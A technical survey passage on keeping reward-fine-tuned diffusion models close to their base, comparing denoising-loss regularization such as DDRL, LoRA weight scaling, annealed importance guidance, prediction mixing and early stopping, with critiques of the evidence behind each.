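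The denoising loss is also a kind of velocity penalty. No network can fully predict random noise, so the expected error splits into a fixed part and a distance from the ideal prediction v* for the stored images:

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_\theta - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|v_\theta - v^*\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The usual velocity penalty measures the distance from a reference network's prediction instead, often at noisy states that the tuned model itself has reached.

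### Early versions for images and speech

ReFL combined its reward loss with the pretraining loss in 2023 to reduce overfitting. In the same year, Fan and colleagues tested two regularizers for supervised tuning alongside their reinforcement learning method. They generated a fixed set of images with the base model and fine-tuned on them, weighting each image by its reward. Their first regularizer, KL-D, adds a constant γ to every weight:

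$$(r+\gamma)\,\|x_0 - f_\theta(x_t)\|^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the clean image. A larger γ makes the weights more equal, which brings training closer to ordinary denoising. The ideal solution multiplies the base distribution by r + γ instead of $e^{r/\beta}$. In the earlier example, where paintings start at a probability of 0.1 and earn a reward of 1, γ = 1 raises their probability only to 0.18.

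The second regularizer, KL-O, leaves the weights alone and adds a distance from the base model's prediction:

$$r\,\|x_0 - f_\theta(x_t)\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f_{\text{base}}(x_t) - f_\theta(x_t)\|^2$$

If the base model's predictions were ideal for its own images, the γ terms in KL-D and KL-O would have the same average gradient, but the KL-O gradient would be less noisy. The averages no longer match if the developer generates the images with classifier-free guidance, because guided images follow a different distribution from the unguided predictions.

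Fan and colleagues found that KL-O improved visual quality more than KL-D. On the prompt "A green colored rabbit", KL-O raised the aesthetic score and reduced some visible faults, but generally lowered ImageReward. Eight raters preferred images from the KL-regularized reinforcement learning method to those from supervised tuning with KL-O, for both quality and match to the prompt. This comparison does not isolate the regularizer's effect, because only the reinforcement learning method generated new images during training.

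*DLPO* fine-tunes the text-to-speech model WaveGrad2 with the denoising loss included in the reward. As published, the algorithm computes this loss on speech that the tuned model has just generated, not on recordings, so the loss does not bound the forward KL from the data. It also doesn't preserve variety, because a model that always produced the same waveform for a given text could learn to denoise it perfectly.

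The method still worked well in the paper's tests. The reward, a predictor of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.90 to 3.65, and a held-out predictor rose from 3.74 to 4.02. DPOK's penalty gave 3.18 and 3.76, while DDPO, with no penalty, lowered both scores. All the penalties had a coefficient of 1, but this does not make them equally strong. Eleven listeners also compared an earlier version of DLPO with the base model, preferring DLPO in 67% of comparisons and the base model in 14%. They did not hear speech from the other methods.

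A denoising loss on data can also accompany a preference loss. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two to tune diffusion models that control robots. Its preference loss has no reference model. Its denoising loss covers the whole training dataset, so unlike MaPO's denoising loss, it also preserves behaviour outside the preferred examples.

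### The DDRL objective

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, applied the idea to large video generators at NVIDIA. Their method, DDRL, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[h\!\left(\frac{r-Z}{\beta}\right)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta), \qquad h(u) = -e^{-u}$$

The KL divergence is between distributions over whole paths, and $\tilde p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of paths obtained by gradually adding noise to the stored data. For each prompt, Z is β times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the stored data. Ye and colleagues prove that the optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which is the reward-tilted distribution with the stored data in place of the base model.

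Training does not need a copy of the reference model, because the denoising loss compares the network's prediction with the noise added to the sample. As NVIDIA explains in its summary of DDRL, the reference model only supplies samples, so existing data can replace it.

For each prompt, the training program generates a group of N videos and computes their advantages. It also adds noise to a stored example for the same prompt. At each training step along the sampling path, it then minimizes

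$$\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t) - \epsilon\|^2 - A\,\log p_\theta(x_{t-dt}\mid x_t), \qquad A = \frac{r-\text{mean}}{\beta\cdot\text{std}}$$

With eight videos and ten training steps, this takes 160 network evaluations per prompt. Computing the denoising loss at only one random noise level per video reduces the number to 88. After 256 iterations, the 88-evaluation version had a slightly higher reward on text-to-video generation (0.636 compared with 0.627) but a lower one on image-to-video generation (0.143 compared with 0.180).

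### Whether the optimality theorem applies

A forward KL penalty does not normally lead to the reward-tilted distribution. For any reward term g, setting the derivative of $\mathbb{E}_p[g] - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p)$ to zero gives

$$p(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{c - g(x)}$$

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. With DDRL's transform h and the exact Z, c is zero and the formula becomes the reward-tilted distribution. With the plain reward, g = r/β, the optimum is different:

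| Example | β | Reward-tilted optimum | Plain forward KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, 10% of the data, reward 1 | 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
| Paintings, 10% of the data, reward 1 | 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |
| Artefact, one in a million, overrated by 1 | 0.1 | 2% | 90% |

At β = 0.1, the plain forward KL preserves more photographs, which earn no reward but make up most of the data. But it also allows the artefact to dominate the output. If ordinary images fall to 10% of the output, the forward KL is 2.3 nats, so the penalty is 0.23 points, while the expected reward rises by 0.9 points.

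The transform prevents this by limiting the benefit of a very high reward, since h levels off at zero. But Ye and colleagues leave it out of DDRL's training algorithm to keep the scale of the rewards comparable with other methods. They also replace Z with the group's mean reward, which would shift the optimum even if they kept the transform. With β = 0.5 and a mean of 0.1, paintings would make up 34% of the output instead of 45%.

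The theorem is therefore correct, but it does not cover the algorithm they ran. The ideal optimum of that algorithm could contain more artefacts than the reward-tilted distribution. Short training may avoid the problem, because the policy gradient can reinforce a rare artefact only after the model has generated it.

The paper's argument against the reverse KL is also incomplete. Ye and colleagues say the KL penalty becomes unreliable when the tuned model reaches noisy states on which the base model had little training. In one run with β = 0.1, the measured divergence stabilized, but noise textures still appeared in the videos. But the path KL compares two samplers, and it is exact at every state, however poor the base model's predictions are there. If the total were small in nats, videos that the base model almost never makes could not become common. The measured divergence can be stable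 while the total is large, especially if the code averages over the millions of coordinates in a video latent.

### Human votes on video

The main experiments fine-tuned the 2-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video generator. Training used 256 GPUs for the smaller model and 1,024 for the larger, with another 512 to compute rewards. The project took about a million GPU-hours, more than 15% of which went to choosing the baselines' settings.

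Fifteen voters made about 9,600 blind comparisons between pairs of videos. The table covers the models tuned on VideoAlign, which scores visual quality, motion and fidelity to the prompt. DDRL's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Model and task | Reward: untuned | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | DDRL | Lead over untuned | Lead over DanceGRPO | Lead over Flow-GRPO |
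|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, text to video | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.408 | 0.604 | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B, image to video | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.069 | 0.177 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 14B, text to video | 0.359 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.555 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B, image to video | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.134 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

DDRL also led in all 12 comparisons between models tuned on a second reward, VBench. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 24 leads has a standard error of three to five points, so several could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain all 24, although they are not independent, because the same tuned model produced both kinds of video. Half of the voters were authors of the paper, who might have recognized a method's style even without labels.

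These results come from 128 training iterations. In a longer test of 256 iterations, DDRL beat the base model in 32% of comparisons and lost in 16%. The DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO runs won at most 8% and lost at least 32%.

The votes do not show how much of DDRL's benefit comes from the forward KL restraining the model, because DDRL also received extra supervised training. It trained on real videos from the high-quality dataset that developers had already used to fine-tune the base model, while the other methods used only the prompts from that dataset. The test prompts also resembled the dataset, and the vote did not include a model trained on the denoising loss alone.

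This extra training can have a large effect. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues applied DDRL to a model that had no supervised fine-tuning. Its reward and denoising loss were comparable to those of a model that first had 20,000 iterations of such fine-tuning on 512 GPUs.

Guidance may also have helped DDRL, since the voters saw videos made with it. DDRL removes the prompt in 20% of its denoising examples, so it also keeps training the unconditional prediction, which guidance uses. DanceGRPO usually trains without guidance and has no denoising loss.

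### A comparison at similar text accuracy

In a smaller experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Ye and colleagues removed the advantage of real data by using images from the base model for the denoising loss. They trained on text rendering and chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy.

| Model | Text accuracy (proxy) | ClipScore | PickScore | ImageReward | DDRL's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
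| Untuned | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | 53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | 22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | – |

DDRL achieved 92% of Flow-GRPO's gain in text accuracy and kept the held-out scores at the untuned model's level. Voters preferred DDRL by 22 points, and the difference in accuracy is too small to explain that lead. This comparison is therefore the better evidence that a denoising loss can outperform a reverse KL penalty.

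This is still only one comparison on one task. DDRL used a third of Flow-GRPO's usual learning rate, which by itself could reduce drift. The stored images also came from the base model with guidance at 4.5, so the denoising loss trained some of the effect of guidance into the network. The experiment does not measure variety across seeds, which the forward KL should protect best. Ye and colleagues instead take the high held-out scores as a sign that diversity survived.

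The survey of GRPO methods by Liu and colleagues cites DDRL's results as proof that data regularization is critical in large-scale training, but does not test this itself.

### Choosing the stored images and the weight

The denoising loss preserves only what the stored images contain. If they include no watercolours, the loss does not directly penalize the model for losing that style, and if they are blurry, it pulls the model toward blurry images. Images from the base model are easy to produce for any prompt, but training on them also preserves the base model's mistakes. In the text-rendering experiment, many of the stored images contained misspelled text, and the reward had to correct the spelling while the denoising loss preserved the backgrounds.

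The weight of the denoising loss needs tuning for each task. Ye and colleagues set β to 0.01 for video and gave the denoising loss a relative weight of 0.001 for images. The increase in the loss during training is a better guide than its size, because much of the loss is noise that no network can predict. In their experience, models whose denoising loss had risen by more than 10% mostly produced hacked outputs.

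However, a low denoising loss does not guarantee good images. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that a deterministic sampler can generate poor images even when its error on noised data is arbitrarily small. An early mistake can move the sampler to a state that almost never occurs in noised data, where the training loss does not measure its error. Small errors can also matter to a viewer, since a few pixels can determine whether a hand looks right.

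They tested a related limit on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tuned one model on ImageReward with adjoint matching, then trained a second model on the first model's images with the denoising loss. The second model's reward levelled off well below the first's, so training with the denoising loss did not reproduce some of the properties that the reward measured, even though the training images had them.

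The distance-based reward that Passaro and colleagues add to RAM also uses samples from the base model, but it evaluates the images the tuned model generates. Training to a GenEval score of 0.95 took 7% longer with this reward than with RAM alone at a penalty coefficient of 3.

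## Scaling LoRA weights back toward the base model

A developer has to choose a KL coefficient or a denoising-loss weight before training, and must train again to try another value. Scaling the LoRA weights is a way to adjust the model's distance from the base after training. The developer multiplies the trained correction BA to each weight matrix W by a factor α:

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,BA$$

With the LoRA correction BA scaled by α, the weights W + αBA give the base model at α = 0 and the tuned one at α = 1, so a single training run yields a range of models. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DRaFT, reports that images change smoothly as α goes from 0 to 1. The developer can merge αBA into W, so sampling takes no longer than before. The factor α must multiply the product BA, since multiplying both B and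 A by 0.75 would shrink the correction to about 0.56 of its size.

### What scaling does to the output

If the correction is small, the network's prediction changes in proportion to α. The KL divergence of a step is proportional to the square of that change, so halving α cuts the divergence at a given noisy state to about a quarter.

Ideal scaling multiplies the model's log-ratio to the base model by α. If the model has reached the reward-tilted distribution for β, this gives the reward-tilted distribution for a larger coefficient, β/α. In the earlier example of a rare artefact that the scorer overrates, most images contain the artefact at β = 0.2. Ideal scaling with α = 0.6 gives the distribution for β = 1/3, which had the highest average quality among the values listed.

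A model that has collapsed is harder to repair. Suppose the base model's pictures are standard Gaussian numbers and the reward is the number itself. Tuning has moved the mean from 0 to m and reduced the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. If a deterministic sampler follows a weighted average of the two models' predictions, with weight α on the tuned model, the output is again Gaussian, with standard deviation $0.1^\alpha$:

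| α | Share of the reward gain kept | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 94% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0% | 1 |

Reducing α slightly is worthwhile, since α = 0.75 loses 6% of the reward gain and increases the spread by 78%. But even at α = 0.5, the spread is only a third of the base model's. The reward-tilted distribution for this reward has a standard deviation of 1 at every β, so scaling back a collapsed model is not equivalent to training it with a stronger KL penalty.

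### Full weights and averaged checkpoints

The same operation works without LoRA. The developer interpolates between the two complete sets of weights:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Clark and colleagues liken LoRA scaling to the work of Wortsman and colleagues (2022), who interpolated between the weights of pretrained and fine-tuned image classifiers.

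Checkpoint averaging takes the mean of weights saved at several points in one run. This cancels some of the random movement between checkpoints, but it brings the model closer to the base only if the average includes early checkpoints. If training moved the weights along a straight line, every scaled or averaged model would match some earlier checkpoint. Scaling can therefore outperform early stopping only because the weights follow a curved path. DiffusionNFT and centered reward distillation instead use averaged weights to provide a slower-moving model during training.

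Averaging the LoRA matrices B and A separately can go wrong because it doesn't average their products. If one run ends with B and A and another with −B and −A, both produce the same correction, BA, but the averaged matrices are zero. Clark and colleagues nevertheless got smooth blends of style by adding LoRA parameters from separate PickScore and HPSv2 runs, each with its own weight. Adding the two models' predictions instead would have required running both networks at every step.

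### DRaFT's comparison with early stopping and KL

Clark and colleagues compared three ways to reduce overfitting to a reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, held out PickScore, and looked for models that scored well on both. First, they scaled the LoRA weights of the finished model. Second, they used earlier checkpoints from the run. Third, they added a penalty on the squared difference between the tuned and base models' noise predictions, with a separate training run for each coefficient.

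All the runs used DRaFT-LV, a version of DRaFT-1 that adds fresh noise to each finished image to get extra gradients for the last step. A run of 10,000 updates with 16 images each took about eight hours on 16 TPUv4 chips. LoRA scaling generalized best to PickScore, but the paper shows the comparison only as a plot, without numerical values or repeated runs.

Clark and colleagues computed the KL penalty only at the last denoising step, which put it at a disadvantage. In another experiment, they applied LoRA only toward the end of the 50-step sampling process, and the images changed substantially only when it was active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. Much of the tuned model's effect therefore arises at steps that the penalty did not measure. The penalty still restrains those steps indirectly, because all steps share weights, but a penalty on the whole sampling path might have done better.

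PickScore is also a weak check on overfitting to HPSv2. Both scorers are fine-tuned from the same vision-language model, OpenCLIP-H, so they may share faults. They do differ, since training on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth as much. The comparison covers one pair of scorers in one direction and one base model from 2022, without human ratings or a measure of diversity.

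Every run also had weight decay, which pulls LoRA weights toward zero and so the model toward the base. Its effect must have been slight, because with the published learning rate and schedule, weight decay alone would shrink each LoRA matrix by only about 4% over the run.

Clark and colleagues trained their largest model for twice as long on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, then multiplied its LoRA weights by 0.75 to reduce overfitting. Unscaled models trained on HPSv2 or PickScore alone had lost diversity and photorealism.

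Jena and colleagues also tried two ways to prevent collapse during training, and neither worked well. Randomly switching off 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units (dropout) still led to near-identical images. They explain that averaging over the dropout creates another fixed reward, so their collapse lemma still applies. A reward for differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make images overly stylized.

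*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also found that DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2.1 score while other scores and visible quality fell. It addresses this by taking gradients from a smoothed version of the reward model.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) provides some support for the low ranking of KL. It reports that a KL penalty mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it show similar reward hacking at comparable rewards. However, the Flow-GRPO runs on GenEval had much better image quality with the penalty than without it at the same reward.

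### Scaling as a quadratic penalty

Jena and colleagues offer a theoretical interpretation of LoRA scaling. Let f(θ) be the training loss, here the negative of the average reward, and suppose that training ends at its minimum, $\theta_{\text{base}} + \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$. Near that point, the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl whose shape is given by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. Now add a penalty of the same shape, centred on the base model:

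$$f(\theta) + a\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives the new minimum:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{1+a}\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

Scaling by α therefore has the same result as training with a penalty of strength a = 1/α − 1. For α = 0.75, the strength is 1/3.

The lemma assumes local convexity, meaning that the loss curves upward around the tuned model. This is reasonable if the tuned model is at a minimum of the loss. But the proof also uses the quadratic approximation at the scaled weights, which may be far from the tuned model. At α = 0.25, they are three quarters of the way back to the base model, and the proof doesn't show that the approximation still holds there.

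The assumption that training reaches a minimum is less plausible, because developers usually stop while the reward is still rising. If the loss gradient is still nonzero at the final weights, the penalized solution is a scaled-back version of a minimum that training never reached, and it may not lie on the line between the base and tuned models. LoRA further weakens the assumption because it searches only low-rank corrections, so the gradient over the full weights may be nonzero even after training converges.

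*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that at least one model was not at a minimum. The paper starts with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that DDPO had tuned to produce highly compressible images, and moves its predictions further from the base model's in the same direction. Increasing the distance by 60% reduced the compression ratio, for which lower is better here, from 0.45 to 0.18. DDPO has no KL penalty to offset this better reward. The test extrapolates predictions instead of weights, but the two are equivalent for small changes.

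The form of the penalty matters mainly because it determines how much of the fine-tuning change is kept in each direction. The lemma is stated for Tikhonov, or L2, regularization, but its proof weights the penalty by the Hessian. A plain L2 penalty of strength a would multiply the change along a direction of curvature h by h/(h + a). With a = 1, it would keep 91% of the change where h = 10 and 9% where h = 0.1, whereas LoRA scaling keeps the same fraction in both directions.

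The Hessian measures how sharply the reward curves as the weights change. A change that ruins diversity but hardly affects the reward therefore incurs almost no penalty in the lemma's objective. For small changes, the path KL is also quadratic in the weight change, but its matrix measures how strongly each change alters the sampling steps. LoRA scaling would match a KL penalty only if the two matrices were proportional, which there is no general reason to expect. The lemma is a useful way to think about α, but it doesn't guarantee image quality or diversity.

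### Annealed importance guidance

LoRA scaling pulls the tuned model toward the base model equally at every sampling step. Jena and colleagues argue that this pull should be strongest early, when sampling determines the kind of image, and weakest later, when it adds detail. They illustrate this with a mixture of two narrow clusters. Sampling from a very noisy state can still lead to either cluster, but sampling from a nearly clean state leads only to the closer one.

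Their method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), begins sampling with the base model and gradually hands over to the tuned one. At each step it mixes the two predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\text{AIG}} = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}} + (1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_\theta, \qquad \gamma(t) = 1-(1-t)^p$$

The base model's weight falls from 1 at t = 1 to 0 at t = 0. With p = 2, it is still 0.75 at t = 0.5 and averages two thirds over the whole process. Jena and colleagues tested seven values of p between 1 and 5. As with α, a developer can change p without retraining.

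AIG takes its name from annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that gradually moves samples from an easy distribution to a difficult one. That method weights the samples to correct for an imperfect transition, but AIG makes no such correction. The lack of correction is essential to AIG's success, because its schedule ends at the tuned model's distribution, which has lost its variety. Choices made early in sampling persist because the sampler has too few steps left to move to a different kind of picture.

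The approach also requires that a high-reward image exist close to the one the base model has started. Jena and colleagues consider this a fair assumption for changes of style but doubtful for counts, attributes and spatial relationships. If the base model has already started to draw three giraffes, the tuned model may take over too late to add a fourth. In their experiments, image quality improved greatly, but how well images matched the prompt improved little.

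### Frontiers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL

Jena and colleagues compared AIG, LoRA scaling and KL penalties on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, with PickScore or HPSv2 as the training reward. They took the KL runs from their coefficient sweep. They measured rewards on the PartiPrompts and HPSv2 prompt sets, and diversity on 40 complex prompts with 50 images each.

| Training reward | AIG | LoRA scaling | KL penalty |
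|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Best frontier on both models | Competitive on FID, but low recall and high spectral distance, especially on SDXL | Usually behind LoRA scaling |
| HPSv2 | Best overall, by a smaller margin | Appears behind KL | Appears ahead of LoRA scaling |

LoRA scaling has good FID but poor recall, which suggests that it restores the average look of the base model's images more readily than their full range. A model can improve its FID by returning to the base model's usual colours and textures while still failing to produce many of the images the base model can. The high spectral distance fits this explanation.

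In the DRaFT comparison, Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and ranked LoRA scaling above KL regularization. Jena and colleagues also trained on HPSv2 but found the reverse. Clark and colleagues judged the methods by a second reward and Jena and colleagues by diversity, so each ranking may be right by its own criterion, but neither shows that one method is better in general.

The diversity measures probably favour AIG. They compare each model's images with the base model's, and Jena and colleagues used the same random seeds for both. AIG follows the base model early in sampling, so many of its images should share a layout with the base image from the same seed. This overlap would show that AIG preserves the base model's compositions, as intended, but using new seeds would test diversity more fairly.

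AIG also scored higher than LoRA scaling on ClipScore for every prompt set except photographs, where it scored slightly lower. Jena and colleagues attribute the lower score to the tuned model's cartoonish style, which AIG preserves better because the tuned model controls the final steps.

The 36 participants in the user study cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine images. They preferred AIG to unregularized DRaFT for both diversity and quality, with no loss of fidelity to the prompt. Some participants voted much more often than others, but giving each person equal weight did not change the result. The study did not include LoRA scaling or the KL runs, so the evidence for AIG's advantage over both comes only from automatic scores.

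When AIG and LoRA scaling perform similarly, AIG's extra computation is a further reason to prefer LoRA scaling. AIG runs both models at almost every step, which roughly doubles the sampling time. With 25 steps and classifier-free guidance, an image takes about 100 network evaluations instead of 50. Using LoRA with AIG saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of evaluations. Switching abruptly from the base model to the tuned one during sampling would avoid the extra computation, but Jena and colleagues leave this option for future work.

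### Mixing predictions in newer models

Jin and colleagues tested a simpler mixture on the flow model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using checkpoints trained with Flow-GRPO. Their method, reinforcement learning guidance, keeps the weight w on the tuned model constant throughout sampling:

$$\hat v = (1-w)\,v_{\text{base}} + w\,v_\theta$$

They argue that this is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient from β to β/w. The argument assumes the tuned model has reached the reward-tilted distribution. They acknowledge that this assumption is an idealization and does not hold for GRPO. Averaging predictions at each noise level also doesn't generally produce the corresponding mixture of final images, as the collapsed Gaussian example shows.

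The table gives their results for a model tuned on text rendering. The last two columns show each change from the base model as a share of the change at w = 1.

| w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | Share of accuracy gain | Share of aesthetic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.543 | 5.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 | 71% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.838 | 5.25 | 86% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.886 | 5.20 | 100% | 100% |
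| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 | 107% | 135% |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 | 113% | 200% |

Scaling the LoRA weights back to w = 0.6 recovers a quarter of the lost aesthetic score and gives up a seventh of the accuracy gain, which is slightly better than a proportional trade-off. Scaling them beyond the tuned model is a poor trade-off, because w = 2.8 doubles the aesthetic loss and increases the accuracy gain by only 13%.

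These results also roughly test the lemma's quadratic approximation. If accuracy followed a parabola with its peak at w = 1, the model would keep 64% of the gain at w = 0.4 and 84% at w = 0.6, close to the measured values. The parabola also predicts a fall back to 64% at w = 1.6, but measured accuracy rose there. This model was trained with a KL penalty, so even perfect training would not have reached the highest accuracy.

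*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mixing can predict the result of training at another β. They trained SDXL with preference losses such as Diffusion-DPO at six values of β from 500 to 10,000, then mixed the base model with a model trained at a low β to imitate each higher value. At every sampling step, the method multiplies the two models' Gaussian densities, raised to the powers 1 − λ and λ. When both Gaussians have the same variance, the result is a Gaussian centered on the weighted average of their means, which is the same constant mixture with sampling noise added.

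Across 15 pairs of coefficients, the mixture's average PickScore differed from the retrained model's by a mean of 0.00036 and a maximum of 0.0011. These small errors are less impressive because β had little effect on PickScore: the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.0014. The two models could also have matching average scores but produce different ranges of images.

Raising λ above 1 eventually degraded the images and produced artefacts like those of reward hacking. Manujith and colleagues warn that extrapolation can make the combined variance invalid, but when the two variances are equal, the combined variance is the same for any λ and stays valid. The degradation more likely occurs because the extrapolated predictions take the sampler to states that neither model handles well.

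Both methods run two models at every step, as AIG does, but neither paper tests AIG's base-first schedule. They save the most compute when used to choose the regularization strength. A developer can train once with a weak penalty, sample at several values of λ to find the best trade-off, and then retrain at β/λ to get a single model that samples at normal speed.

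## Early stopping and choosing a checkpoint

A developer can save checkpoints during training and release one from before the images got worse, instead of scaling back the finished model. This works with any tuning method and needs no extra training run. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name early stopping and KL regularization as the two widely used safeguards against overoptimization, but say there was little statistical evidence for either.

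### Why a short run stays near the base model

Each update moves the weights only a little, so a small number of updates can't move them far. In DDPO, Black and colleagues make four updates for every 256 images, or about 780 updates after 50,000 images. At their learning rate of 0.00001, few weights could have moved by more than about 0.008 by then.

In the simplest case, early stopping is equivalent to a KL penalty. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the reward is the picture's value, a KL penalty stops the mean at a shift of 1/β. Without the penalty, each step of gradient ascent with learning rate η moves the mean by η, so n steps move it by ηn. These shifts are equal when β = 1/(ηn). With η = 0.01, stopping after 200 steps gives a shift of 2, as does a penalty with β = 0.5.

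Most rewards level off eventually. Let θ be the change in one weight, θ* the change that maximizes the reward, and h the curvature of the reward around that maximum. Early stopping and a quadratic penalty $a\theta^2/2$ then give

$$\theta_{\text{stopped}} = \theta^*\big[1-(1-\eta h)^n\big], \qquad \theta_{\text{penalized}} = \theta^*\,\frac{h}{h+a}$$

For any stopping time, some value of a makes these equal. With many weights, however, that value differs from one direction to another. The table shows this for 100 steps at η = 0.01.

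| Curvature h | Share of the full change reached | Equivalent penalty a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.0003 |

Early stopping therefore barely restrains changes in directions where the reward is sharply curved. A KL penalty restrains changes according to how much they alter the images. It can hold back a change that quickly raises the reward but ruins the images, while early stopping may come too late to prevent it.

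### Where the match breaks

Black et al. and Clark et al. both train with AdamW, which rescales gradients so that its steps are about the same length whether the gradient is large or small. If the reward in the Gaussian example is multiplied by ten, plain gradient ascent moves the mean ten times as far in 200 steps, and so does a KL penalty with the same β. AdamW still moves the mean by about 2, which now corresponds to β = 5, so the penalty equivalent to a given number of AdamW steps depends on the scale of the reward.

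The learning-rate schedule also affects how much training a given number of steps represents. In their longer runs, Clark and colleagues keep the learning rate constant for 100 steps and then decrease it with the inverse square root of the step number. Summed over all 10,000 steps, the learning rate equals that of about 1,900 steps at the full rate, and 69% of that total falls in the first half of the run. A checkpoint from the midpoint may therefore be much more than halfway to the final model.

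Noise in the reward gradient adds a random walk to training, so two runs that stop at the same step can end up at quite different distances from the base model. In the Gaussian example, gradient noise with a standard deviation of 10 typically moves the mean by about 1.4 over 200 steps, compared with the intended shift of 2. This random deviation keeps growing as training continues, whereas a penalty keeps it bounded.

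The number of images is also an unreliable measure of training. Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with either 2 or 100 updates per batch of 256 images. The 100-update version used a third of the learning rate, but its weights could still move about 17 times as far per batch. It raised the proxy reward faster but had worse held-out scores at the same proxy reward.

Results from Passaro and colleagues suggest that KL regularization can be better than early stopping alone for image models. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text rendering with RAM, using several penalty coefficients, and evaluated the first checkpoint in each run to reach a score of 0.96. With a coefficient of 2, the Fréchet distance from the base model's images was 219 and the diversity was 0.128. With a coefficient of 5, the distance was 137 and the diversity 0.192, although the run took twice as long. Early stopping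 therefore did not make up for the weaker penalty. For language models, Black and colleagues cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), which suggests that KL regularization may be no better than early stopping in practice.

### Choosing without a measure of true quality

Since the proxy's curve does not show when to stop, the developer needs another signal.

Scoring images with a held-out reward is the fastest way to compare checkpoints. Black and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes four seconds per image on an A100 GPU, so generating 500 images takes about half an hour per checkpoint, and scoring them adds little time. The main risk is that the held-out reward shares errors with the training reward, as HPSv2 and PickScore may because they have a common backbone.

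The earlier example of an overrated artefact shows what happens when the held-out scorer shares some of the proxy's error. The proxy scores the artefact at 2, but its true quality is −1. Suppose the held-out scorer has half the proxy's error and scores it at 0.5. The table shows the ideal optimum as β falls, which stands in for training longer.

| β | Proxy reward | True quality | Held-out score |
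|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1/5 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 0.68 |

The held-out score peaks too late. A developer who stopped at that peak would lose nearly half of the quality available at β = 1/3. If the held-out scorer shared the whole error, its score would never fall.

Averages over prompts can also hide a decline on a single prompt. Black and colleagues trained one model on four prompts with ImageReward and tracked the LAION aesthetic score. Within 25,000 images, the aesthetic score dropped for "four wolves in the park", the only one of the four prompts for which they report a drop.

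Using a panel of reward scorers reduces the errors they don't share. If three scorers have independent errors of equal size, averaging them cuts the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 14%. *GRPO-Guard* uses a panel of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward as its "gold score". This is a reasonable check on models trained for object counting or text rendering, but a weaker one on its PickScore runs, because HPSv2 may share errors with PickScore. Each added scorer also needs memory and computing time.

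Developers can guard against a collapse across seeds, which scores for single images cannot detect, by rejecting any checkpoint whose diversity falls below a set share of the base model's. Measuring diversity requires many images per prompt. Passaro and colleagues use 64, which for 40 prompts would take almost three hours per checkpoint at four seconds an image. The diversity floor is also hard to set. On GenEval prompts, a floor of 75% would have excluded every tuned model in their comparison, including those trained with a diversity reward.

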